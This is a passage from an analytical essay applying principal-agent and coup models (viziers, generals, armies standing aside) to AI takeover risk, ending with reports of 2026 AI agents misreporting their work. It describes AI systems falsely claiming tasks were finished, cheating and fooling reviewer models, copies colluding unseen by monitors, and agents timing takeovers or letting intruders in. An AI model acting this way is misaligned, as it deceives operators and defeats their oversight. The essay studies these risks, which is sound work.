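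Even if a good comparison showed that child rulers were replaced more often than adult rulers, the cause could be their weak position rather than their poor judgement. A child ruler has few supporters of his own, and his regent often controls the treasury and the palace guard. The regent also has a reason to act soon, because his power will end when the child grows up.

Another participant objected that Hanson's argument is about the average agent, while Christiano's fear would come true if just one powerful agent turned on people. If 100 agents each have an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will.

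Historians have better figures for coups than for regents. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, cite a count of 260 coups between 1919 and 2004, which made up nearly 9 per cent of all changes of leader worldwide. In dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, coups caused more than two-thirds of unconstitutional changes of leader. Some countries had far more coups than others. Syria had at least eight successful ones between 1950 and 1970.

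These figures show that agents regularly take everything from a principal when no court or police force has power over both. Such losses are far larger than the small percentages that economists find among employees. The figures don't show how many generals could have seized power and chose not to.

### A vizier who knows the odds

*Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) offers an explanation, which Armstrong's examples do not, of why a cleverer adviser should be more dangerous than a dull one. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, credits it with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

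In the model, a ruler chooses a vizier, or chief minister. An enemy then plots against the ruler and offers the vizier a bribe to join in. The vizier judges whether the enemy is strong or weak, and a more competent vizier judges more accurately. If he takes the bribe and the plot fails, the ruler punishes him.

In an invented example, half of the ruler's enemies are strong and half are weak. With the vizier's help, a strong enemy wins 90 per cent of the time and a weak one 30 per cent. The vizier's post is worth 10 to him, and he loses both the post and the bribe if the plot fails. If he stays loyal, the ruler is safe and the vizier keeps his post. He therefore accepts a bribe only if its value multiplied by the plot's chance of success is more than 10.

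A vizier who knows nothing about the enemy puts the chance of success at 60 per cent, so he wants at least 10/0.6 = 16.7. One who can see that the enemy is strong puts it at 90 per cent, so he will accept 10/0.9 = 11.1. The abler vizier accepts less because he knows he is taking less of a risk, not because he is greedier or less scrupulous.

The table gives the smallest bribe a vizier would accept when he believes the enemy is strong. It also covers a second ruler, whose loyal palace guard halves every enemy's chance of success.

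| How often the vizier judges the enemy correctly | Smallest bribe, weak ruler | Smallest bribe, well-guarded ruler |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a guess) | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 60% | 15.2 | 30.3 |
| 70% | 13.9 | 27.8 |
| 90% | 11.9 | 23.8 |
| 100% | 11.1 | 22.2 |

If every enemy can pay 15, the weak ruler is safe with a vizier who is right 60 per cent of the time. A vizier who is right 70 per cent of the time betrays him whenever the enemy looks strong, and the ruler falls in 36 per cent of cases. With a vizier who is never wrong, he falls in 45 per cent of cases. The well-guarded ruler can hire the best vizier available, because even that vizier would want more to betray him than any enemy can pay.

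This is why weak rulers pick mediocre ministers. They avoid complete fools, because a vizier who cannot recognise a weak enemy wastes money preparing for it. In the example, the vizier who is right 60 per cent of the time mistakes 40 per cent of weak enemies for strong ones, and the ruler accepts the expense to keep his throne.

Threats do little to solve the problem, because only a ruler who survives can carry them out. Suppose the weak ruler promises to seize a traitor's family estates, which are worth another 10. A vizier who knows the enemy is strong sees only a one in ten chance of losing them, so the threat lowers the value of betrayal by just 1, from 13.5 to 12.5. Loyalty is worth 10. To change his mind, the ruler would have to threaten a total loss of more than 35. If the plot were 99 per cent certain to succeed, the figure would be more than 485.

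Promised rewards have the same weakness. If a strong enemy would win half the time even against a loyal vizier, the vizier counts every promised reward at half its value.

An able vizier also gives his ruler no warning that he might try to take the throne. A vizier who judged the odds badly would join a hopeless plot and get caught, but an able one refuses such plots.

### A correction to Hanson's claim

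In Egorov and Sonin's principal-agent model, a smarter agent is more dangerous, other things equal. They published it in an economics journal eight years before Hanson wrote that the literature contained no such result, so his claim is wrong as a statement about the whole literature.

Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, also models why dictators sometimes prefer incompetent subordinates. In each period, a subordinate chooses how loyal to be, which determines the dictator's chance of survival, and also carries out another task, such as economic policy. The title's mention of outside options suggests a different reason for distrusting able people. A brilliant finance minister has less reason to be loyal than a dull one appointed out of friendship, because a new regime would probably want to keep only the brilliant one.

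Hanson can still say that most agency models do not make intelligence dangerous. The danger depends on what the agent knows more about. The surveyor who measures the soil more accurately is a better one to hire, because the owner also benefits from that knowledge, but a vizier who knows more about the ruler's weakness can better choose when to betray him.

Hanson's rich child might therefore benefit from abler managers in a country with good courts, but be worse off with abler ministers in a palace without them. Egorov and Sonin's model does not show which situation is closer to ours with AI, but it does show that we cannot assume by default that an agent's ability is harmless.

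### Generals and their armies

A ruler can try to manage without a minister he distrusts, but few states can manage without an army. An army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Machiavelli warned that a mercenary captain would either be able, and so impossible to trust, or incompetent, and so would ruin his employer.

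McMahon and Slantchev argue that this account is incomplete, because a general who seizes power inherits the government's enemies. When soldiers overthrew the government of Mali in March 2012, for example, the Tuareg rebellion in the north continued. A general who expects to lose to those enemies anyway has little to gain from a coup.

In their model, the ruler chooses a general and decides how many resources to give him. The army's strength is the general's competence multiplied by those resources. A force of strength *s* beats one of strength *t* with probability *s*/(*s* + *t*), and the ruler's own guard has strength 1. Personal rule is worth 1 to the general, his present position is worth *b*, and attempting a coup costs him *c*. He loses everything if the outside enemy, whose strength is *T*, defeats him. He stays loyal if

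*b* × *s*/(*s* + *T*) ≥ *s*/(*s* + 1) × *s*/(*s* + *T*) − *c*.

The left side is what he gets by defending the ruler. On the right, he has to defeat the ruler's guard and then the enemy.

McMahon and Slantchev illustrate the model with *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.3. An army of strength 4 would beat the guard 80 per cent of the time.

| Strength of the outside enemy | Army's chance of beating it | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup |
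|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The same general with the same army defends the ruler against a dangerous enemy and overthrows her when the enemy is weak.

If the ruler knows how strong the enemy is, she can always prevent a coup. Against an enemy of strength 1, she would like an army of strength 3, which would win 75 per cent of the time, but its general would stage a coup. She can prevent this by limiting the army's strength to about 2.2, which reduces her chance of winning only to 69 per cent.

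A ruler gets into trouble when her general knows more about the enemy than she does, which is likely because studying enemies is his job. She risks a coup if she builds a large army and the enemy turns out to be weak, and defeat if she keeps the army small and the enemy turns out to be strong. McMahon and Slantchev therefore blame coups on disagreement about the threat, not on its size. They point to studies in which coups are rarer during wars and crises, when the danger is plain to everybody. Those studies offer other explanations, for example that soldiers at the front have fewer chances to plot.

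McMahon and Slantchev disagree with Egorov and Sonin about competence. In their model, a ruler should always hire the most competent general she can find and then limit his resources. She pays for resources but not for competence, and a general who is twice as competent needs half as many troops.

One test of whether rulers want able commanders only in wartime used Saddam Hussein's Iraq. If they do, Hussein should have removed his able commanders after the war with Iran ended in 1988. Of the 27 men who served under him in the high command in 1987 and 1988, 19 kept their posts or were promoted over the next few years. Two died, two retired, and the fate of four is unknown. But this is one dictator and a small group whose members had already survived years of his suspicion. Hussein may have kept these men because they were able and also posed unusually little threat to him.

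Both models can be right because "competence" refers to a different ability in each. A ruler can offset a general's skill in battle by giving him fewer troops, but she cannot as easily offset a vizier's knowledge of when she is vulnerable.

### Armies that stand aside

An army can also bring down a ruler by staying in barracks while a popular uprising or a rebellion removes the government, as Paine (2022) points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have less reason to fight for the old one. Paine thinks dictators fear competent armies mainly for this reason, and less because of coups.

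Paine's *Supporting Information for "Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma"* gives the conditions under which a competent army prefers each kind of disloyalty. An army that fights the rebels and loses keeps only part of what the new regime would otherwise have given it. Suppose that part is half, and that ruling the country is worth 1 to the army and its present position is worth 0.5. Suppose also that the army would beat the rebels 80 per cent of the time and that a coup would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

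| What the army would get if it let the rebels win | Value of defending the ruler | Value of a coup | Value of standing aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (the rebels would keep the army) | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 (the rebels would destroy it) | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The army stands aside when the rebels are moderate, even though it would probably have won, but defends the ruler against rebels who mean to destroy the whole ruling class. A strong outside threat therefore makes a competent army loyal only if the army could not hope to live with that threat.

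Paine's model also shows that an army may stop considering coups as its prospects under the next regime improve, because standing aside becomes more attractive. A dictator who counted only coups would then think his army was becoming more loyal, even though his own chance of survival was falling.

Some rulers respond by accepting a less competent army in exchange for officers who depend on them personally. These officers have a reason to fight for the ruler because they could not expect to keep their posts under anyone else.

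### When the agent becomes the ruler

In Egorov and Sonin's model, the vizier sells out his ruler to somebody else. In a newer model by Zhaotian Luo, Scott Gehlbach and Spencer Pantoja, the agent can take the throne himself, and then he needs agents of his own. Economists have usually taken for granted who the principal is. Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025) note in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* that this assumption makes no sense in a dictatorship unless a strong third party is willing to uphold the ruler's claim. They add that taking the throne may be an agent's only way out, since a dictator may kill or imprison a minister who resigns.

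In their model, the threat of a coup also helps hold the dictator to his promises to his minister. No court can enforce those promises, but the minister can punish a broken one by trying to overthrow the dictator.

An abstract in the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026) gives two reasons why able agents are more dangerous to a ruler. They are more likely to win a coup, and they gain more from winning because they are better at preventing the next one. A ruler has to share enough of his income with an able agent to make loyalty worthwhile.

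A much simpler model of one ruler and one agent, again with invented numbers, illustrates their results. The throne is worth 100, and an agent's chance of seizing it is his ability divided by the sum of his ability and the ruler's. The ruler must therefore pay 50 to keep an agent with an even chance of winning loyal. A dull agent has ability 0.25 and adds 4 to the ruler's income, a middling one has ability 1 and adds 30, and a brilliant one has ability 4 and adds 45. The table shows what the ruler gains or loses by hiring each agent and paying for his loyalty.

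| Ruler's ability | Dull agent | Middling agent | Brilliant agent | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −16 | −20 | −35 | Rule alone |
| 4 | −2 | +10 | −5 | Middling agent |
| 16 | +2 | +24 | +25 | Brilliant agent |

Gehlbach names the three outcomes after historical figures. Idi Amin of Uganda had no regular right-hand man in his eight years in power and often acted as his own minister of defence. Stalin relied on Vyacheslav Molotov, who was competent but less able than Trotsky. Kemal Atatürk was so able that he could safely rely on the equally able İsmet İnönü, who later succeeded him as president of Turkey. Gehlbach considers such partnerships rare.

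A more valuable throne makes delegation harder. If the throne in the table were worth 200, the ruler of ability 4 would have to pay the middling agent 40 for work worth 30, so he would do better alone.

The model is still in progress, and its three well-chosen examples of dictators illustrate the theory but don't test it. Its central result still matters for Hanson's question, because it makes the danger depend on the agent's ability relative to the ruler's, so that abler agents benefit able rulers on balance but leave weak rulers worse off.

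### From palaces to AI systems

Most AI agents today are in a position more like an employee's than a general's. Companies can call on courts and the police, and an operator can replace an AI system overnight without risking an armed revolt. A general already commands soldiers who are used to obeying him, but to replace its operator, an AI system would have to get people to help by persuading, paying or deceiving them, or use machines it controls instead.

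The political models apply where an AI agent could escape the control of those institutions. Egorov and Sonin's argument carries over most directly. An agent that runs the computers at an organisation may know their weaknesses better than the organisation's managers do, and a more capable agent will judge more accurately whether an attempt to take control would succeed. Like the weak ruler, a developer can give sensitive work to less capable systems, but then has to accept worse work.

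McMahon and Slantchev advise the ruler to hire the ablest agent and limit its resources, much as careful operators already restrict an AI agent's permissions. But the limit has to be more exact when the agent is more capable. Their general has a competence of 16, so if he secretly acquires an extra 0.01 units of resources, he adds 0.16 to his army's strength. An agent with a competence of 16,000 would add 160 with the same extra resources, and would then beat a guard of strength 1 more than 99 per cent of the time. The advice also assumes that the ruler controls everything the agent can use, which isn't true of an agent that can earn money or break into other computers.

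An outside threat would keep an AI agent loyal only if the agent would face the same threat without its principal. A company might rely on an AI system to defend it against a rival. If the rival would delete the system, the system has a reason to fight. If the rival would keep it running, or if the rival's own AI system wants the same things, it lacks that reason, like an army that expects to survive a revolution. It could let an intruder in by failing to raise the alarm. Investigators would find this hard to tell from an honest mistake, and a developer who looked only for active attempts to seize control would miss it.

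Human plotters also face difficulties that AI systems might avoid. McMahon and Slantchev note that plotters must prepare in secret, trust one another not to back out, and win over or neutralise the units outside the plot. They suggest these difficulties may help explain why the huge armies of the Soviet Union and China stayed out of politics. Copies of one AI system with the same goals would have less reason to betray one another, although they would still need a way to communicate without their operators noticing.

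Similar copies would also make power more valuable to a usurper. A general who takes the throne must then worry that his own generals will overthrow him, which makes the throne worth less to him. An AI system that could staff a government with copies of itself might not have that worry, provided the copies shared its goals and those goals did not put each copy's own interests first.

One premise of the army models may not hold for AI. McMahon and Slantchev assume that every general would seize power if he were sure of success and had no enemy to fight afterwards, or in their notation, that *b* + *c* is less than 1. They assume this to keep the problem interesting, because a general for whom it is false stays loyal however able he is and however many troops he commands. An AI developer would like to build that kind of agent, either by making *b* large or by instilling the firm refusal that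 Carlsmith favours, which would make *c* large. She would still have to distinguish it from an ambitious agent that stays loyal only while it faces a strong enemy.

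## Agents more capable than their principal

Egorov and Sonin's vizier is dangerous because he knows more about his ruler's enemies than the ruler does. A minister can also be cleverer than his ruler while reading the same reports, or have powers that his ruler lacks. Hanson and his critics call all these advantages "smarter", though each affects a principal differently.

### Knowing, reasoning and acting

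Suppose a homeowner calls a plumber about a blocked drain. The plumber may know more facts than she does, because he has put a camera down the pipe. He may reason better from the same facts. When they both look at the camera's pictures, he can tell that a joint has moved, while she sees only a dark tube. Or he may be able to do more, because he owns a digger and can drive it.

She can make up for missing facts by looking at the pictures herself. But this won't help if she can't interpret them, just as a chess novice sees the same pieces as a grandmaster and still loses. Even if she understood the drain perfectly, she could not dig it up. New actions are a separate danger, because the general bound on losses from small differences in goals can become useless when the agent has more options.

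An AI agent could have all these advantages over its user. It may have read documents she has not, and it may draw conclusions from them that she would miss and write software that she could not.

### Whether intelligence is a kind of information

Economists have a detailed theory of asymmetric information, where one side knows more facts than the other, but much less to say about one side reasoning better. Christiano thinks the existing theory covers both. He pointed out to Hanson that the models with infinitely smart agents also have infinitely smart principals. If economists adapted these models to principals and agents with limited reasoning, he expected the costs to resemble those of asymmetric information. He also thought most researchers would model a difference in cognitive ability this way.

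For example, suppose mending the drain is worth $2,000 to the homeowner. The job costs the plumber $200 if the blockage is simple and $1,000 if a joint has moved, and the two are equally likely. Both of them have the pictures. If neither could interpret them, he would expect the job to cost him $600 and would accept that as a fixed price, leaving her $1,400 better off.

If he alone can interpret the pictures, he will refuse $600 whenever a joint has moved. Her best offer is then $1,000, which he always accepts, leaving her with $1,000. If she offered $200, he would accept only half the time, and she would average $900. His average rent is $400, the same as if he had hidden the pictures from her.

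Hanson replied that only some kinds of information cause agency problems, such as what an agent knows about his own ability and effort. He saw no obvious reason why smarter agents would have much more of this information, and said that smarter people do not seem to be worse agents. If the plumber's intelligence only helps him find the right pipe, the homeowner benefits, as the owner did from a more accurate surveyor. Hanson asked anyone who thinks relative intelligence creates large agency problems to produce a model in which it does.

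His distinction is sound, but it is less reassuring when an agent reasons better about everything, because the agent would also be better at working out how much it could charge and how little work would pass inspection. Human experts are often far better at their jobs than at bargaining, so experience with them may not show what happens when both abilities improve together.

But Christiano's comparison doesn't by itself imply a catastrophe. The homeowner loses $400 of a possible $1,400 gain, and is still $1,000 better off than with a blocked drain. She knows that the plumber can interpret the pictures and she can't, and she sets her offer accordingly. A principal who knows the limits of her knowledge can avoid the worst losses by refusing bad terms. She is in much more danger if she is wrong about the agent and doesn't realise it.

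### How delegating can leave a principal worse off

A perfectly rational principal delegates only when she expects to gain by it. A particular agent may still rob her, but if her probabilities are right and refusing leaves her with what she had, she cannot lose on average by having the option to delegate.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this point in the comments on Hanson's post. He thought the natural way to fit AI into agency theory was to make the principal less rational than the agent. He argued that an AI system could conceivably leave people worse off, but that the standard model cannot represent this because a rational principal always does at least as well as she would by keeping all control. The models therefore assume that delegating won't leave the principal worse off, and provide no evidence for it.

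A principal loses the protection when she misjudges the agent. Suppose that 80 per cent of contractors are honest, and that hiring an honest one earns an owner $100,000 while hiring any other costs her $900,000. She vets every applicant, and the honest ones always pass. The table shows her average gain or loss if she hires everyone who passes.

| Share of dishonest applicants who pass | Chance that someone who passes is dishonest | Average result per applicant |
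|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | $35,000 gain |
| 50% | 11% | $10,000 loss |
| 100% | 20% | $100,000 loss |

If dishonest contractors get better at passing her vetting, a rational owner who knows this will stop hiring once more than about 44 per cent of them pass. She then loses the benefit of good contractors but is no worse off than before she met any. An owner who still thinks her vetting catches three-quarters of the dishonest ones will keep hiring. She expects to gain $35,000 per applicant but loses up to $100,000.

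The opposite mistake costs less. An owner who wrongly believes her vetting is useless hires nobody and misses an average gain of $35,000, but she does not risk her savings.

A more capable dishonest agent is better at passing whatever test the principal uses, so greater capability can lead her to make the serious mistake of trusting it. A principal can use the framework of Herrmann and colleagues to work out what would be rational given her beliefs about an agent, but not whether those beliefs are correct.

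Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020) notes the argument that agency problems cause only bounded losses and adds that "several others disagree". Shah also set out an argument that he said AI safety researchers generally accepted. It holds that nothing requires superhuman agents to treat people well, just as nothing requires people to treat gorillas well, so people should have a good technical reason to expect good treatment, and that they do not have one. This puts the burden of argument on those who expect good treatment, the reverse of Hanson's position.

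### The search for a less rational principal

Hanson told his critics that economists had already modelled perfectly rational agents working for principals with limited reasoning, and that these models did not show huge added rents. When a reader asked which models he meant, Hanson suggested Google Scholar searches and linked to three works. The reader reported that in all three, either the agent was less rational than the principal or both were equally limited.

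Carlier and Davidson had little more success. They report in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that they searched extensively and consulted several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. In one of them, *Moral Hazard With Unawareness*, either the principal or the agent can be the limited one. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that modelling a limited principal is certainly possible, but that economists' questions have usually required a limited agent. A review of behavioural contract theory, the branch that allows for psychological mistakes, found that nearly all applications assume a fully rational principal.

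One reader noted that Carlier and Davidson did not explain how they searched, so nobody else could repeat the search or easily spot what it missed. But Hanson could have answered them by naming a few suitable papers.

Economists have studied large differences in capability where the principal is the more capable party. In models of "exploitative" contracting, the principal is a sophisticated firm and the agent is a customer who makes mistakes. Suppose a bank offers a card with benefits worth $100 to a customer who expects to pay $20 in late fees. The bank knows that people like her usually pay $300. She accepts, and ends up $200 worse off than if she had refused. Someone who hires a superhuman AI system may be in much the same position as this customer, despite being the principal.

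The usual models cannot show whether smarter agents are worse. A participant in the discussion of Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019) pointed out that a model cannot represent differences in intelligence if every party in it reasons perfectly. The participant also suspected that such models give the parties very few actions to choose from.

### Actions that only the agent has thought of

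A few agency models do allow the principal to overlook something. In one, by Carlier and Davidson, an employer does not realise that her worker can improve his short-run results at the expense of her later profits. The worker is better off if he knows he can do this, and the employer is worse off when he does.

Suppose a shop owner hires a manager for one year and pays him 10 per cent of that year's profit. He can cancel maintenance, which would raise this year's profit by $200,000 and lower next year's by $400,000. If he does, his bonus rises by $20,000, and over the two years she loses $200,000 in profit plus the extra bonus. If she had thought of this, she could have paid him 10 per cent of both years' profit, and cancelling maintenance would then have cost him $20,000.

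A less clever manager would not have thought of cancelling the maintenance, and he and the owner would both have followed the contract as she intended. Here, a cleverer agent is worse for the owner because he finds an action she has not considered. He need not be greedier or have secret information about the shop.

Carlier and Davidson put a more extreme example to the economist Daniel Garrett. Suppose a principal rewards an AI system for reducing carbon dioxide, and the only method she can think of is capturing and storing the gas. If a chemical reaction could also reduce carbon dioxide but would indirectly kill everyone, she may be giving the system an incentive to kill everyone. Garrett thought economists might pay little attention to such cases because the conclusion is so immediate. He warned against reading the literature as evidence that such cases cannot happen.

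Carlier and Davidson slightly misremembered an example by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification. The machine develops a catalyst that restores the water's chemistry but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, so people slowly suffocate.

Carlier and Davidson doubt that more models of this kind would reveal much about AI. A modeller has to assume which actions exist and which of them the principal overlooks. The result follows almost immediately from those assumptions, which are what people disagree about. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, for instance, thinks that designers can easily prevent harmful actions by adding simple terms to a system's objective. No agency model could show whether he had forgotten one, and nobody knows what actions a superintelligent system might discover.

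Hanson considered this unfair to economists. He said that unawareness is surely common in real agency relationships, so if models without it failed to explain real problems, economists would have had every reason to add it. He concluded that anyone who blames unawareness for a future disaster must claim either that unawareness will be very different with AI or that modeling it would be a real contribution. He thought people who make the second claim should build the models. He also argued that a model can be useful even when its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions, as they do in supply and demand.

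Carlier and Davidson accepted that a sudden AI catastrophe would involve unawareness on a far larger scale than in ordinary human cases, and that this difference from past experience is a reason to doubt the scenario. But they thought a sudden and massive gap in intelligence would fairly naturally lead to unawareness on that scale.

Human principals can be unaware of many of the tricks open to their agents and still survive, because they learn from their losses. The shop owner loses $220,000 to the maintenance trick once, and then writes a better contract. If managers invent one such trick every ten years, her losses average $22,000 a year. An agent that invented ten a year would cost her $2.2 million a year, and she would probably dismiss it. She can rewrite the contract or dismiss the agent only if she notices each trick and can survive its first use, so her experience doesn't show how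 she would fare against a single trick that cost her the whole shop.

### What capability does to the betrayal condition

In the betrayal condition, an agent breaks with its principal when

*pG* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *I* > *S*.

Greater capability can change several of these terms at once. Most obviously, it can raise *p*, the chance of success. This also gives failure less weight, because the value of failing, *F*, is multiplied by 1 − *p*. The table uses the numbers from the employee who considered robbing her company, with a pay-out worth 4, an aversion to the theft of 0.5 and a job worth 1. Positive numbers mean that the agent expects to do better by betraying its principal than by staying loyal.

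| Chance of success | Advantage of betrayal if failing is worth −3 | Advantage if failing is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.0 | −4.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 2.43 | 2.36 |

The harsher punishment lowers the value of betrayal by 3.5 when the agent has an even chance of success, but by only 0.07 when the agent is 99 per cent sure of success. A threat can therefore stop restraining an agent as it becomes more capable, even if the threat and the agent's goals stay the same.

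Capability can also reduce *I*, the agent's aversion to what it would have to do, because an agent that knows many ways to take control can pick the one it objects to least. If each workable plan independently has a 95 per cent chance of involving something the agent refuses to do, such as telling a lie, an agent with one plan has a 5 per cent chance of finding it acceptable. The chance of finding at least one acceptable plan rises to 40 per cent with ten plans and 99.4 per cent with 100.

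The weak point in this calculation is its assumption of independence. A rule against taking control without permission excludes every takeover plan, however many the agent can think of, whereas a rule against lying excludes only the plans that involve lying. Developers who rely on an agent's scruples therefore need it to object to the takeover itself as well as to the usual methods, and to recognise an unusual takeover as a takeover.

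If the agent is certain to succeed and has some route that violates none of its scruples, the condition simplifies to *G* > *S*. Carlsmith has found this case useful for understanding the traditional argument that a superintelligent system would take over.

He also warns that this is an extreme case, and that in other cases the chance of failing still matters. In his example, a person might well get away with robbing a local drug store, but the difficulty still affects whether the robbery is worth attempting.

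Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have such an advantage if AI improved extremely fast, but he does not think this is at all certain. The chance of success depends on the defences as well as on the agent. When the first superintelligence arrives, somewhat weaker AI systems will already exist, including earlier generations at the same company. These may have spent a long time improving the company's computer security and looking for weaknesses in its monitoring. Other companies' systems will probably be improving quickly too.

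### Competition among agents

Having several agents can protect a principal who understands less than any of them. Suppose the homeowner gets bids from two plumbers who can both interpret the pictures of her drain. If they compete fully, they bid the price down to $200 for a simple blockage and $1,000 for a moved joint. On average she pays $600 and keeps $1,400, the same as if she could interpret the pictures herself.

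Carlier and Davidson cite a similar argument from research on agency rents. A principal who can auction a job among otherwise identical agents can choose the one with the smallest incentive problem, and so pay the smallest rent. They expect some rents to remain, because eliminating them would require near-perfect competition, which is rare.

An auction helps prevent overcharging but can make betrayal more likely. A plumber who plans to copy the homeowner's keys and rob her can bid $100 for the simple job and still profit. An honest plumber cannot match that bid, so if she chooses only by price, she will hire the thief. An AI agent that wanted access to a company's computers might likewise offer the best work on the best terms.

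Principals also compete with one another. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano suggests that some states might slow their use of systems they do not understand, but expects those states to fall behind quickly, economically and militarily. Carlier and Davidson add that a principal might know her agent could do something catastrophic, without knowing what, and still do better on average by using it, particularly in wartime. Her decision to use it could leave the rest of humanity worse off.

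Suppose that each of ten countries can gain 30 by using such a system, which has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which every country would lose 1,000. A country goes ahead because its gain of 30 exceeds its own expected loss of 10. If all ten do so and the risks are independent, the chance of a disaster is about 9.6 per cent, and each country has an expected loss of 96, more than three times its gain. All of them are then worse off than if none had delegated, even though no country misjudged its agent or acted irrationally.

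### AI systems that advise the principal

The homeowner could also send the pictures of her drain to an AI system and ask what is wrong. If it interprets them correctly and tells her the truth, the plumber loses his advantage, and she can offer him the right price. A principal with good AI advisers might be much less intelligent than her agent and still not have to bargain or judge plans alone. This is probably the best reply to the worry about less rational principals, because it doesn't require people to become smarter.

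An adviser can be less dangerous than the agent it assesses. Carlsmith points out that checking whether a proposed action is suspicious, or looking for a hidden weakness in software, does not seem to require a system that pursues long-term goals. People can also use systems that do not plan and act for themselves, or ordinary tools whose behaviour they can verify. A weaker adviser may be enough in contests where the defender has a natural advantage.

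But he expects that restricting a superintelligent agent will take a great deal of work by systems about as capable as the agent. If those systems could also betray the principal, she has a new agency problem with them as her advisers. Rauba and colleagues argue that a language model delegating to another model faces the same combination of hidden information and conflicting goals as a person delegating to a model. An adviser might be honest but fooled by the agent, or it might understand the agent and cover for it. If the principal cannot judge the agent's advice, she may not be able to judge her adviser's either.

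### Copies of one model

Competing agents and independent advisers protect a principal only if they do not work together. If the two plumbers agree to bid $1,000 for every job, an average of $400 again goes to whichever one the homeowner hires. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson himself lists easy coordination among agents as one of the things that make agency harder.

Carlsmith gives two reasons why AI systems might cooperate against people. They might share long-term goals, or they might have different goals but strike a deal that each expects to benefit from. Copies of one model are more likely to share goals, although he notes that this is not guaranteed. If each copy wanted power for itself, they would be rivals, like the clones of a psychopathic egoist.

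The copies might not need to communicate. According to Carlsmith, systems can also coordinate by correctly anticipating what the others will do. A copy assigned to check another's work can predict well whether the other would report it if their roles were reversed, based on what it would do itself. An operator who monitored messages between the copies would not catch a plot coordinated this way.

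Suppose a takeover would succeed only if five systems all took part, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being willing. If they come from five developers and their motives are independent, the chance that all five are willing is one in 100,000. If they are copies of one model and share the same motives, it is 10 per cent. Real systems from different companies would fall between these cases. Carlsmith expects some correlation between different versions of a model, between successive generations, and between models that different companies trained using similar methods.

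He also distinguishes coordinated power-seeking from cases in which several systems go rogue separately. Suppose one company's best model escapes the company's control and people ask another company's model for help. The second model might also stop taking instructions, even though the two have never cooperated and have different goals. This could happen if both were waiting for a good opportunity and the first model's escape gave the second one.

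Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to avoid a situation in which one superintelligent agent could take over alone, but his optimism depends on other powerful AI systems keeping it in check. He therefore thinks it is much harder to avoid a situation in which people stay in control only because those systems collectively choose not to seize power or because people manage to restrict what they can do.

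## How AI agents now fail the people they work for

Companies and researchers now give AI agents tasks that last for hours or days, and some have published what went wrong. Much of it looks like ordinary shirking. In more serious cases in the summer of 2026, agents attacked outsiders who had nothing to do with their work.

### Unfinished work reported as finished

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described the milder failures in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He reports that when he used Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult tasks with little supervision, they often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down problems in their work.

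Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to rebuild a program so that users could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the program's functions but left the program running on the old ones, and it added no way to interrupt anything. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually made the change, the model said it had not.

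This is shirking, like the contractor's skipped site visits. The model also tended to skip the parts that were hardest to check, as we would expect from Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory.

Some of the conduct was worse than laziness. On certain very hard tasks with no clean automatic test, Greenblatt saw models cheat well over half the time, usually without making this clear. A second AI system reviewing the work caught many of these problems, but it sometimes believed the first system's write-up and concluded that nothing was wrong. Countermeasures he designed for his own projects removed about 80 per cent of one problem and about half of another.

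These are one researcher's impressions, and he chose tasks near the limit of what the models could do. He expects people who supervise a model closely on routine programming to see less of this. He also can't always tell a dishonest report from an incompetent one.

A human shirker gains leisure, but it is less obvious what a model gains. Greenblatt guesses that developers trained the models on tasks that are hard to grade, and that the grading rewarded work that looked good. He calls the resulting tendency "apparent-success-seeking". He thinks it comes from a jumble of habits that scored well in training, together with motivated reasoning (finding excuses for a conclusion one already wants). He does not think it amounts to a coherent hostile goal or deliberate sabotage. The models usually admitted the truth when he asked them directly, which a determined deceiver would not do.

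### How overselling could become dangerous

Greenblatt nevertheless expects this tendency to be catastrophic if nobody ever fixes it. One reason is that AI companies plan to hand much of their safety research to AI systems. That research is hard to judge even when everyone involved is honest. If the systems produce poor work that looks good, people may rely on safety methods that don't work. This resembles the neglected drainage in the house example.

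A more direct danger arises if models come to pursue apparent success over longer periods and by more ambitious means. A system aiming for a good score on today's task can gain by hiding a mistake, but one aiming for its work to look successful for years has a reason to tamper with whatever people use to check it, and eventually to stop them from checking. Companies might accidentally encourage this if they try to reduce overselling by training models on real work for customers. A model trained that way could develop the goal of keeping anyone in the outside world from ever noticing its tricks.

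The way companies choose their training methods could also favour scheming. If training rewards cheating, but a company keeps only the methods that produce well-behaved products, the remaining models may be those that cheat in training and behave well elsewhere. A model that secretly sought power would behave this way, but so might some harmless models.

Greenblatt thought it about 70 per cent likely that the specific problems he described would shrink greatly in the year to April 2027, and about 45 per cent likely that they would almost disappear. He was more confident that premature stopping would improve than that overselling would. He thought similar problems would very probably persist on work so hard to check that human experts often disagree about it.

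### Seven hundred agents and a scoring program

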